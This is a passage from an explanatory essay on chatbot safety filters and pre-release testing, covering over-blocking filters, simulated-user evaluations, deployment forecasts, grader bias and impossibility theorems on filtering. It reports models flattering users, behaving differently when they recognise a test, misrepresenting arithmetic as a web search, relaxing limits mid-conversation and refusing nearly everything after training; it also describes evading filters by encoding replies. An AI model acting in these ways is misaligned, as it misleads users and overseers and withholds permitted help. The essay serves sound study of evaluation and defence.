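For biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the filter. Over several weeks, it rewrote the filter's rules to describe the allowed harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. The resulting update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but this claim is much less precise than the one about fallbacks.

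Both sides can cite the update in their favor. If Anthropic could remove 85% of biology fallbacks within two months without losing much protection, the original filter was far broader than necessary. But because Anthropic did not hold Fable 5 back, people in other fields could use it for part of that time.

Professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their blood tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered Fable 5's fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has since set up a programme that gives verified life science organisations more permissive filters. The programme helps researchers at recognised laboratories more than students or independent scientists.

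### Is there always a price for safety?

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that no filter increases safety without causing more false alarms, less useful replies or longer delays. They tested commercial filters, small classifiers and general language models acting as filters. Five sets of prompts contained attacks, and five others tested whether the filters would let legitimate requests through. One of the second five, PHTest, consists of prompts that sound harmful but are not.

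The researchers gave each general model three versions of its instructions. The brief version listed the forbidden categories, the detailed version defined them with examples, and the reasoning version added an instruction to work through the decision step by step.

Their scores are F1 figures from 0 to 1, which make false alarms look rarer than they are. If every prompt in a set is harmless and a filter passes a fraction *p* of them, its F1 score is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). A score of 0.821 therefore means the filter passed about 70% of the prompts and wrongly flagged about 30%. The table applies this conversion to PHTest and the equivalent one to SAGE, a set of harmful prompts.

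| Filter | PHTest score | Harmless prompts flagged | SAGE score | Harmful prompts caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 1.000 | 0% | 0.010 | 0.5% | 0.07 s |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.896 | 19% | 0.835 | 72% | 0.3 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 15% | 0.904 | 82% | 0.05 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, brief instructions | 0.963 | 7% | 0.925 | 86% | 0.4–0.6 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed instructions | 0.957 | 8% | 0.967 | 94% | 0.4–0.6 s |
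| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning | 0.821 | 30% | 0.983 | 97% | 1.8–1.9 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 0.857 | 25% | 0.986 | 97% | 7.9–8.6 s |

Azure's perfect score on PHTest means little, because the filter also let through nearly all the harmful prompts in SAGE. Amazon's Bedrock filter did well on most of the harmless sets, but on one, a popular collection of ready-made prompts, its score of 0.112 implies that it blocked about 94% of them.

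Gemini's results with reasoning show the trade-off that the paper's title describes. Compared with detailed instructions, reasoning caught slightly more harmful prompts, but it nearly quadrupled false alarms and at least tripled the delay. The trade-off was much smaller when Gemini went from brief to detailed instructions. It caught 94% of harmful prompts instead of 86%, while false alarms rose by only about one percentage point and the delay hardly changed. A developer with a poorly instructed filter can often reduce one kind of error without increasing the other much, and the trade-off becomes severe only after the easy improvements have been made.

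Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose filter scored well and had the shortest delay in the table, so buyers have reason to want an independent test. The general models they used are also several generations old, so the rankings are probably out of date, but testing each filter on harmless prompts as well as attacks is still sound practice.

### Training the chatbot to suit its filter

Those comparisons vary the filter but not the chatbot. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) instead train the chatbot to write replies that its filter can easily classify. They call this method Boundary Guidance.

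If developers train a chatbot only to avoid being blocked, it can learn to write replies that score just below the filter's threshold. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that scores 0.5 or more for harm. A reply that scores 0.49 then earns the same reward as one that scores 0.01. Near the threshold, a small scoring error can block a harmless reply or let a harmful one through.

Ball and Haupt give a short proof that the threshold is the worst place for a reply to be. They assume that showing a reply becomes less valuable as its harm score rises, and that blocking it becomes more valuable. A well-chosen threshold lies where the two values are equal. On either side of it, one option is at least as good as both are at the threshold, so the system as a whole does no worse, and usually better, as scores move away from it. Their training reward is therefore

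R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from another model and t is the filter's harm score. A vague answer about sleeping tablets that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05, while clear safety advice that scores 0.05 gets 0.45.

They trained four open-weight models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary requests and 880 harmful questions. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's guard model, served as the filter in training and in the main tests. GPT-4.1 then graded what a user would have received, counting a blocked reply as completely harmless and minimally helpful.

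| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harm fell in every model, while helpfulness changed little except in the smallest. Only the smallest model and Gemma had statistically significant gains in helpfulness, and the largest model's loss was not significant. Boundary Guidance seems to have made these systems less harmful without making them noticeably less useful.

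This training can make a model much less helpful if the model or the filter is weak. When Ball and Haupt removed the helpfulness score from the reward, the three larger models still did well, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way with a much smaller filter, ShieldGemma, became less harmful, but its overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Small developers are the most likely to choose a small filter, so they would need to check for this.

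The formula also gives a blatantly dangerous reply that scores 0.95 the same bonus as safe advice that scores 0.05, because the filter can classify both with confidence. This makes sense only if the filter is always present and reliably blocks the dangerous reply. In another experiment, Ball and Haupt rewarded the models for making their answers to unsafe questions more obviously unsafe, so that the filter would catch them. The filter still missed some of these answers. Harm rose in three of the four models, nearly doubling in the largest, and all four became less helpful.

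The experiments also limited replies to 96 tokens, or a few sentences. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when a chatbot trained with one filter is used with another. Developers will often face that question. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity filter within a month of launch and its biology filter within two months, so a chatbot trained to stay clear of one filter's threshold could soon be used with a different filter.

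## How are chatbots tested with simulated conversations before release?

Any change to a chatbot's model, filters or system prompt can alter its replies, so developers test the combination again before each release. Testing single messages would not have shown what happened to Bing chat after 15 questions. Replaying old conversations in full does not work well, because the user's later messages respond to what an older model wrote. The tester needs a user who reacts to the new model, but paying people to hold thousands of long conversations is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays a person by following a written description.

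### Grading a whole conversation

At Anthropic, policy experts write a description of the simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, played the user when the company tested Claude Fable 5.1. It wrote a message, received Fable 5.1's answer and then wrote the next message.

One description of a simulated user can produce many different conversations. In an invented example, the description might specify a 30-year-old man who has just lost his job, wants the chatbot to agree that his friends are no use to him, and accepts advice politely before returning to the subject. In one run, the chatbot suggests calling a friend, and the simulated user answers that nobody picked up. In another, the chatbot asks about his family, and he complains about his brother.

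Anthropic then grades each conversation against a rubric, a set of criteria written for that area of risk. A conversation passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply among thirty good ones fails it. Because each area has its own rubric, a higher score on elections than on child safety does not mean the model is safer on elections.

The company's newest tests cover influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online. Each of the 16 scenarios is used to generate ten conversations. In each conversation, the simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Many of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as editing copy or sorting posts. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure. In one conversation, the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to produce a posting schedule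 that would have made the accounts look independent of one another.

The child safety results show that simulated conversations can expose problems that single-message tests miss. Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.9% of single harmful messages about child safety, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of the simulated conversations. The table gives the conversation results for four models, with Anthropic's margins of error in percentage points.

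| Claude model | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |

The differences between models in the first column are too small to rank them. The much larger difference between the columns comes from the system prompt. Fable 5.1 reliably refused openly abusive requests in both settings. It failed mostly by giving too much detail, although Anthropic judged that the same detail appears in published material on protecting children and would not help an abuser much. Anthropic had also found weaknesses in child safety when it tested Fable 5, and dealt with them largely by changing the system prompt.

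The system prompt does not help in every area, so a developer who saw only the child-safety results might expect too much from it. In simulated conversations about elections, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 90% of the time without the prompt and 88% of the time with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found two faults that the percentages do not show. Fable 5.1 sometimes gave help before establishing what the user wanted it for, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test that stops at the first refusal would count a conversation with the second fault as a success. Neither fault was pervasive, and the model usually kept refusing the most dangerous steps.

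### Searching for faults nobody listed

A rubric covers only the faults its writers anticipated, so Anthropic also runs a broader search. An investigator model probes the chatbot, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen qualities, including flattery, deception and excessive refusal. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try a different message, so a session may contain dozens of conversations. The judge scores every session on nearly every quality, even when the topic makes a fault unlikely. An average score therefore depends heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose, and is useful mainly for comparing one model with another.

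Most of these tests examine the model without its filters. When Anthropic repeated a smaller version of the search with filters and fallbacks switched on, the complete system scored slightly worse for misaligned behaviour than the model alone. The older models that took over after a flag answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. They may also have been less able to give dangerous help, so the filters did not necessarily make the product more dangerous overall. But the result shows that a developer cannot predict how the layers will behave together by testing each one separately.

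### Counting replies instead of conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes similar tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (harmful dependence on the chatbot). In these "dynamic" tests, a simulated user responds to the model, and a grader checks each of the model's replies. OpenAI's earlier tests of long conversations used dialogue fixed in advance and graded only the last reply. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than earlier models in all the dynamic mental health tests.

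OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations with no failure. Suppose a developer runs 100 conversations of 20 replies each and finds ten bad replies. OpenAI's measure gives 1,990 ÷ 2,000, or 99.5%, no matter which conversations the bad replies are in. Anthropic's measure gives 90% if they fall in ten different conversations and 99% if they all fall in one.

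The same set of conversations could score 99.5% when a company counts safe replies and 90% when it counts safe conversations, so a reader comparing two companies' figures could easily mistake the first company's chatbot for the safer one. Counting replies can show whether one conversation went badly wrong or ten went slightly wrong, but only if the developer also publishes how the failures were spread across conversations. For a person in distress, the conversation is usually the more meaningful unit, since one reply that encourages self-harm matters even if nineteen others were kind.

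### Regenerating real conversations

In both kinds of test, the designers invent the users and deliberately make them difficult, so a score of 84% does not mean that 16% of real conversations go wrong. OpenAI has developed another method, which it calls deployment simulation, to estimate how often failures will happen in ordinary use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to test a new model with simulated conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed account details and identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast of how often the new model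 will misbehave in that way after release.

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI did this with conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would not break the company's harassment policy. The rest come to

100% − 99.9534% = 0.0466%,

or about 466 violations per million replies. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, that would be 46,600 a day. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the rate in real use to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of these replies.

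The method's advantage over simulated users is that real people wrote the messages, but it regenerates only one reply. If the new model becomes more flattering over fifty turns, the sampled conversation will not contain its earlier flattery, because the old model wrote the previous replies. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring about average rates, but a slow decline in a few long conversations would hardly affect those averages, because most conversations are ordinary.

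The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People discussing something shameful or frightening may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat. If so, the forecasts would miss some of the conversations that matter most.

### How well the forecasts matched later use

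Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models and compared their forecasts with the rates that the same graders found after release. Few safety tests are checked against what happens afterwards. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, converted to violations per million replies.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found after release | Rate for the previous model |
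|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 365 | 634 | 560 |
| Hate | 251 | 390 | 179 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 159 | 159 | 250 |
| Emotional reliance | 106 | 321 | 126 |
| Self-harm | 55 | 37 | 51 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 31 | 52 | 35 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was almost exactly right, but the one for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. For harassment, the system card's estimate of 466 was closer to the actual figure than the 365 in the table, which came from a revised version of the method. Both harassment estimates were too low, although OpenAI had expected its estimate to be too high.

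According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behavior with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would be a forecast of about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web.

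For the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts from past conversations, was right in 7, which is close to chance. In the one case the new method missed, both tests predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose by two thirds.

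It takes much less work to forecast that each category's rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. The method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. In the table, the previous model's rate was the more accurate forecast for harassment, emotional reliance, self-harm and delusions, which include all three subjects of OpenAI's dynamic tests. The new method beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot. This counts in its favour because developers mostly want to detect large changes, but they do not know beforehand which categories those will be.

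The registration was also less strict than it sounds. The researchers filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then replaced them in April, after the release, with forecasts from an improved method. They did not look at the results until the day after filing the new forecasts, so they could not have tuned the forecasts to fit the results. They disclose this, along with two errors they later found in their comparison figures. Correcting those errors made their method look worse. The first forecasts did not beat the no-change assumption either.

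Much of the error seems fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own recent conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use, even though the model and the users were the same. The test software must have differed from the live product in ways that affected the rates. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The remaining difficulty is that real rates change over time. While a single model was in use, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week than it changed between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

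Outside researchers can use a weaker version of this method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Earlier projects had selected WildChat's difficult prompts, but OpenAI took a representative sample of the conversations and regenerated the last reply in each. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent data, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. Outsiders could use it to notice a large problem, but it is hardly accurate enough to dispute a developer's figure for a small one.

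### What a clean result proves

Suppose a chatbot passes all 160 of the conversations in a test like Anthropic's set on influence operations. Its true failure rate need not be zero. As with the replies in a single conversation, if the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how high p could be before a clean result became a one-in-twenty fluke. For 160 conversations, the answer comes from

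(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/160) ≈ 1.9%.

A chatbot that fails in nearly one such conversation in fifty could therefore pass the test by luck. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent conversations without a failure. For one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000.

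The same reasoning applies to Fable 5.1's perfect score on child safety. About 140 independent conversations would give a margin of six points around 84%. If the test on claude.ai used about that many, the model could score 100% even with a true failure rate of around 2%.

The 160 conversations are not really independent, however, because they come from only 16 scenarios. Ten conversations with the same simulated persona, pursuing the same aim by the same tactics, will tend to succeed or fail together. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview ten people in each of 16 villages instead of 160 people across a country. They estimate how many independent interviews the sample is worth with the formula

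n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of conversations, m is the number per scenario and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table applies it to 160 conversations. The value of ρ for Anthropic's test is unknown, and the formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures at all.

| Similarity within a scenario (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent conversations | Failure rate that a clean result still allows |
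|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 84 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 16 | 17% |

Simulated conversations cost little to run, but running more of them per scenario soon adds little. With ρ at 0.5, running 100 conversations per scenario instead of ten raises the equivalent number only from 29 to 32. Adding sixteen scenarios would double it to 58, but experts have to write them.

The scenarios are not a random sample of the situations in which the chatbot will be used, though all these calculations assume they are. For example, none of the four models that Williams and colleagues compared gave an unsafe reply to OpenAI's difficult prompts on extremism, so the test did not detect a rise that occurred in real use. The rate of extremist content there went from about 8 per million replies with GPT-5.2 to 46 per million with GPT-5.4.

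Regenerated conversations work better here because the sample can be both random and very large. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, but it would still happen regularly on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Developers have to search for such rare failures with red-teaming and difficult scenarios, which do not measure how often the failures occur in normal use.

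### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Anthropic lists realism first among the possible blind spots of its broad search. The scenarios do not come from real use, so they may not unfold as real conversations would. The company bases only a few sessions on real ones from its staff, partly because a conversation recorded with one model does not fit naturally with another. The search also has limited coverage of very long conversations, and most sessions are in English.

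Simulated users also differ from real ones because developers write descriptions that give them an objective, which they pursue from the first message to the last. Many of the people a chatbot could harm have no such objective. They may change the subject, misread an answer, disappear for three days, or come to depend on the chatbot without ever asking for anything that looks risky. A description can include some of this behavior, but only if the developer thinks of it.

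The evidence on whether such differences matter is indirect. OpenAI's difficult prompts are messages from real people, but they still predicted the direction of change poorly because the company had selected them for having caused trouble before. Simulated users are selected in a similar way and are also invented, so there is no reason to expect failure rates from these tests to be better forecasts. The tests are still a good way to find faults and check whether a repair has worked.

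### Mistakes by the grader

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so models do most of the grading. As with filters, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real violations. Suppose 466 replies in a million break the harassment policy. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless replies will flag 419 real violations and 500 harmless replies. The published rate would be about twice the true rate, even though the model grades more than 99.9% of replies correctly.

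OpenAI's researchers used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that counts too many violations will do so both times, and the forecast can match the later figure while both are wrong. A match shows that the method can predict what the grader will count. The figures reflect how many harmful replies users received only to the extent that the grader matches human judgment. Williams and colleagues say they have checked this, but the grader may still be imperfect.

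OpenAI has had to withdraw tests because of their graders. GPT-5.4 Thinking appeared to do worse than an earlier model on two tests of whether a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning. Staff read the disputed cases and found that the monitor and the grader often used different standards. In some cases, the monitor flagged suspicious behaviour that the grader did not count as the relevant kind of failure. OpenAI concluded that much of the apparent decline probably came from the tests, and dropped both from future system cards until it could fix them.

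A grader may also favour its own family of models. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade records of unacceptable behaviour, and it scored them slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The difference was 0.1 points out of 10, too small to explain any of the results above. The bias is still worth monitoring because Claude Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge in Anthropic's broad search, so a blind spot it shares with the newer model could go unnoticed.

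The rubric can also be wrong, and thezvi suspects this explains Fable 5.2's lower scores. Only people reading the conversations can tell whether it is. They tend to look hardest at results that seem wrong, so they will rarely recheck a mistaken pass on a test they expected the model to pass.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently when something in a conversation suggests a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September 2025, showed signs of recognising the company's tests about 13% of the time, far more often than earlier models. In one conversation about politics, it told the simulated user that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty about what was happening.

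Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after making such remarks. To find out whether recognition was causing the good behaviour, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This is much stronger evidence than the remarks themselves because the researchers changed one thing and observed its effect on behaviour. Even so, the altered model behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Recognition accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

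Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

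Counting how often a model says it is being tested probably understates how often it suspects a test. While testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In one conversation examined with the tool, a simulated user had come to depend heavily on the chatbot over many simulated months. An early version of the model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting a therapist and people in the user's life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions referred to a "reward-model scoring example" and a synthetic conversation under evaluation. The model mentioned that it might be in a test only much later, and briefly.

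Such descriptions are another model's interpretation and can be wrong. If this one is right, the model's good conduct in the test is weak evidence of how it would treat a real user who is lonely. But recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. In other cases, the tool indicated that the model had taken a scenario for a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. A test score could therefore be too low as well as too high.

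Regenerated conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of regenerated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in every group of conventional tests. These were exam questions, programming tasks and staged opportunities to misbehave, many of them easy to identify from their format alone. A well-written simulated chat might be harder to identify. A model's ability to identify a test when asked also doesn't mean it will notice one unprompted. In the staged scenarios, GPT-5.2 mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in its written reasoning 27% of the time, compared with about 0.02% in real use.

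### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of its extravagant flattery. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

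In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update's automatic evaluations had looked good and that real users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so the testers had no score to support their concern, and the company released the update.

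The trial with users, one of the main checks on the model, may have made things worse. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model can win a comparison based on which replies they prefer. The training also favored flattery, because OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as a training signal. OpenAI thought this had weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check.

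The tests missed the flattery because no grader had instructions to look for it. None of the weak points described above is needed to explain this failure. The flattery was so common that a hundred ordinary conversations would probably have revealed it, and the model could pass without recognising that it was being tested, because the tests measured something else.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests and give more weight to testers' impressions. In its broad search, Anthropic now scores every session for excessive praise and agreement. Williams and colleagues track 20 categories, including emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions but not ordinary flattery. Their method also includes an automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have found calculator hacking before release. That is the only new fault the search has had a chance to find, so nobody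 yet knows how reliably it would detect a chatbot that had become too agreeable.

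## Can a filter catch harm that no single reply contains?

Anyone who looked for GPT-4o's flattery could find it in a single reply, but some harm is harder to detect because no single reply contains it. Whether a text does damage can depend on who reads it, what they want it for and what they will combine it with, and a filter that scores one reply at a time has none of this information.

A hypothetical family shares a chatbot that can read its calendar and shopping orders. Ana's husband is planning a surprise birthday party for her on Saturday, and a filter blocks any reply that mentions it. On Monday Ana asks whether Saturday evening is free, and the chatbot answers that her husband has reserved it. On Tuesday she asks about deliveries and learns that the baker is coming at five on Saturday. On Wednesday she asks when her sister will next be in the country, and the chatbot answers Saturday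 morning. The filter correctly passed each reply, since none mentions a party, but Ana has worked out from the three replies together that one is planned.

The same answers would not have spoiled anything if her husband had asked. Ana may not have been snooping, since people ask such questions whenever they plan a week. The filter could have protected the secret by blocking everything about Saturday, the baker and the sister, but then nobody in the family could have used the chatbot to plan the weekend.

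Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can fully solve this problem. Any forbidden text consists of acceptable parts, if only because it consists of letters, so a filter that blocked all the parts would block everything. But they also explain that the problem is smaller in practice, because a person who wants to do harm by combining acceptable answers has to know which answers to ask for and how they fit together. Getting every letter of the alphabet from a chatbot doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to spell. Similarly, Ana's three facts would have meant little to a visitor who didn't know that her birthday was near. Filters are therefore weakest against people who already know a lot, and those people presumably need the chatbot less.

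### Giving the safeguards more to go on

Developers can respond with safeguards that examine more than one reply. Exchange classifiers already evaluate a reply together with the conversation before it. If Ana had asked her three questions in one conversation, such a filter might have detected the harm they were leading to. But she asked them on three different days, so the developer would have to examine activity across her whole account.

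A simple calculation shows how much an account's history can add. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is working on something harmful, and that such a user is three times as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the odds that the user is dangerous are still only about 3 in 10,000, far too low to justify any action. If each question is independent evidence, every further one multiplies the odds by three again, so after n questions they are roughly

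3ⁿ ÷ 10,000.

The chance that the user is dangerous is about 2.4% after five questions and about 86% after ten. None of the ten questions would justify a block by itself, and a filter that checks them one at a time doesn't combine the evidence from them.

Repeated questions, like repeated flags against one account, are rarely independent evidence, so the real probability after ten questions may be far below 86%. The calculation also covers only the questions that a company can connect to one person. When another business builds a chatbot on the model, the model's developer may see thousands of people as a single account. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that monitoring users may be a suitable safeguard for such businesses too, and they are often better placed to do it because they know their customers.

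Monitoring also depends on keeping records. If a company deleted every conversation after 30 days and someone spread a harmful project over 60, the company would never hold all the evidence at once. It could keep short summaries or risk scores for longer than the conversations. That would expose less of what people wrote, but it might discard the details that would clear an innocent user. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer generally doesn't keep their conversations. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5 on those terms. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but it leaves later reviewers with very little to examine.

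Even a complete history may not show whether a person has permission to do something. Security professionals break into computer systems every day at the owners' request, and much of what they ask a chatbot would look the same coming from a criminal. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic says the two cases differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" This is an argument against relying on filters, although Anthropic relies on them heavily. Anyone can claim to have authorization, so Anthropic blocks most of this work for the general public and plans to do so until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.

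Anthropic does that through verified access. It reserves Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, for vetted people and organisations, and it runs verification programmes for security work and the life sciences. It is also trying to make its filters adjust to how far it can trust an account.

Verification shows who is asking, but it reveals much less about why they are asking or what they will do with the answer. A vetted laboratory can employ a dishonest person, and a thief can take over an honest employee's account. The family's chatbot could safely discuss the party with Ana's husband, but he might still reveal something by accident. Verified users therefore need monitoring too, perhaps more than others, because they can get help that is more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards plan for its more dangerous models combines filters with monitoring after the fact, access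 controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, threat intelligence and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

### Two theorems about what filters cannot do

These additions reduce the problem, but two groups of researchers have proved that certain kinds of filter cannot eliminate it, however well a developer trains them. Both proofs depend on assumptions that real chatbots only partly meet.

Glukhov and colleagues study filters that judge a text by its meaning instead of its words. Their first result concerns computer programs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as doing something harmful. No filter can therefore be right about every program a chatbot might write. Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge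 that it does not strictly apply to real ones, although checking what a program will do is very hard on those too.

Their second result covers replies of limited length, so it is closer to real chatbots. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any form the user asks for, as long as the user can recover the original.
- The filter sees only the reply and does not know what the user can recover from it.
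- A harmful answer counts as harmful in whatever form it appears.

Under these assumptions, any innocent-looking reply could be a harmful one in another form. A filter that allows some replies therefore cannot consistently forbid others, and only blocking every reply would guarantee that no harm gets through.

The first assumption was doubtful in 2023, when models made many mistakes following complicated instructions, but it has become more realistic as they have improved. The second has become less realistic. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover filters that consider the user's message along with the reply, and that they did not study filters that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's current system does both. The paper's points about programs and about combining acceptable answers still apply to that system.

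A developer could avoid the second result by limiting the chatbot to replies that people have approved in advance. But someone would still have to check what users could make by combining those replies, and the chatbot would no longer be open-ended.

The other group starts from how much computation a filter needs. A filter has to read everything, so developers usually want it to use far less computation than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful messages from harmless ones. The proof covers filters that check users' messages, run much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings. It also assumes, as many cryptographers do, that some puzzles cannot be solved faster than a set time, however many computers work on them.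 Roughly speaking, the filter fails because the model has enough time to work out something that the filter cannot.

An obvious remedy is a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would have to make that filter trustworthy, and that anyone who could do so might as well use it as the chatbot. This is a fair point about cost, but a developer might still want two capable systems that make different mistakes, since one could catch what the other misses. The developer may not be able to afford to run both on every message, however, and a cascade would cost less but keep the blind spots of its cheap first filter.

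Ball and colleagues' result on replies is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. But it also assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether a reply will turn out to be harmful. The researchers admit that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. Each recommendation might look sensible, and the discrimination might become apparent only after the company had followed the plan.

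From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, because intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. Their theorems show only that some models would defeat every filter of a certain kind, not that Claude or ChatGPT is such a model. The researchers concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed theoretical. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but we can't estimate from it how often a filter will fail.

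### What the theorems mean for a developer

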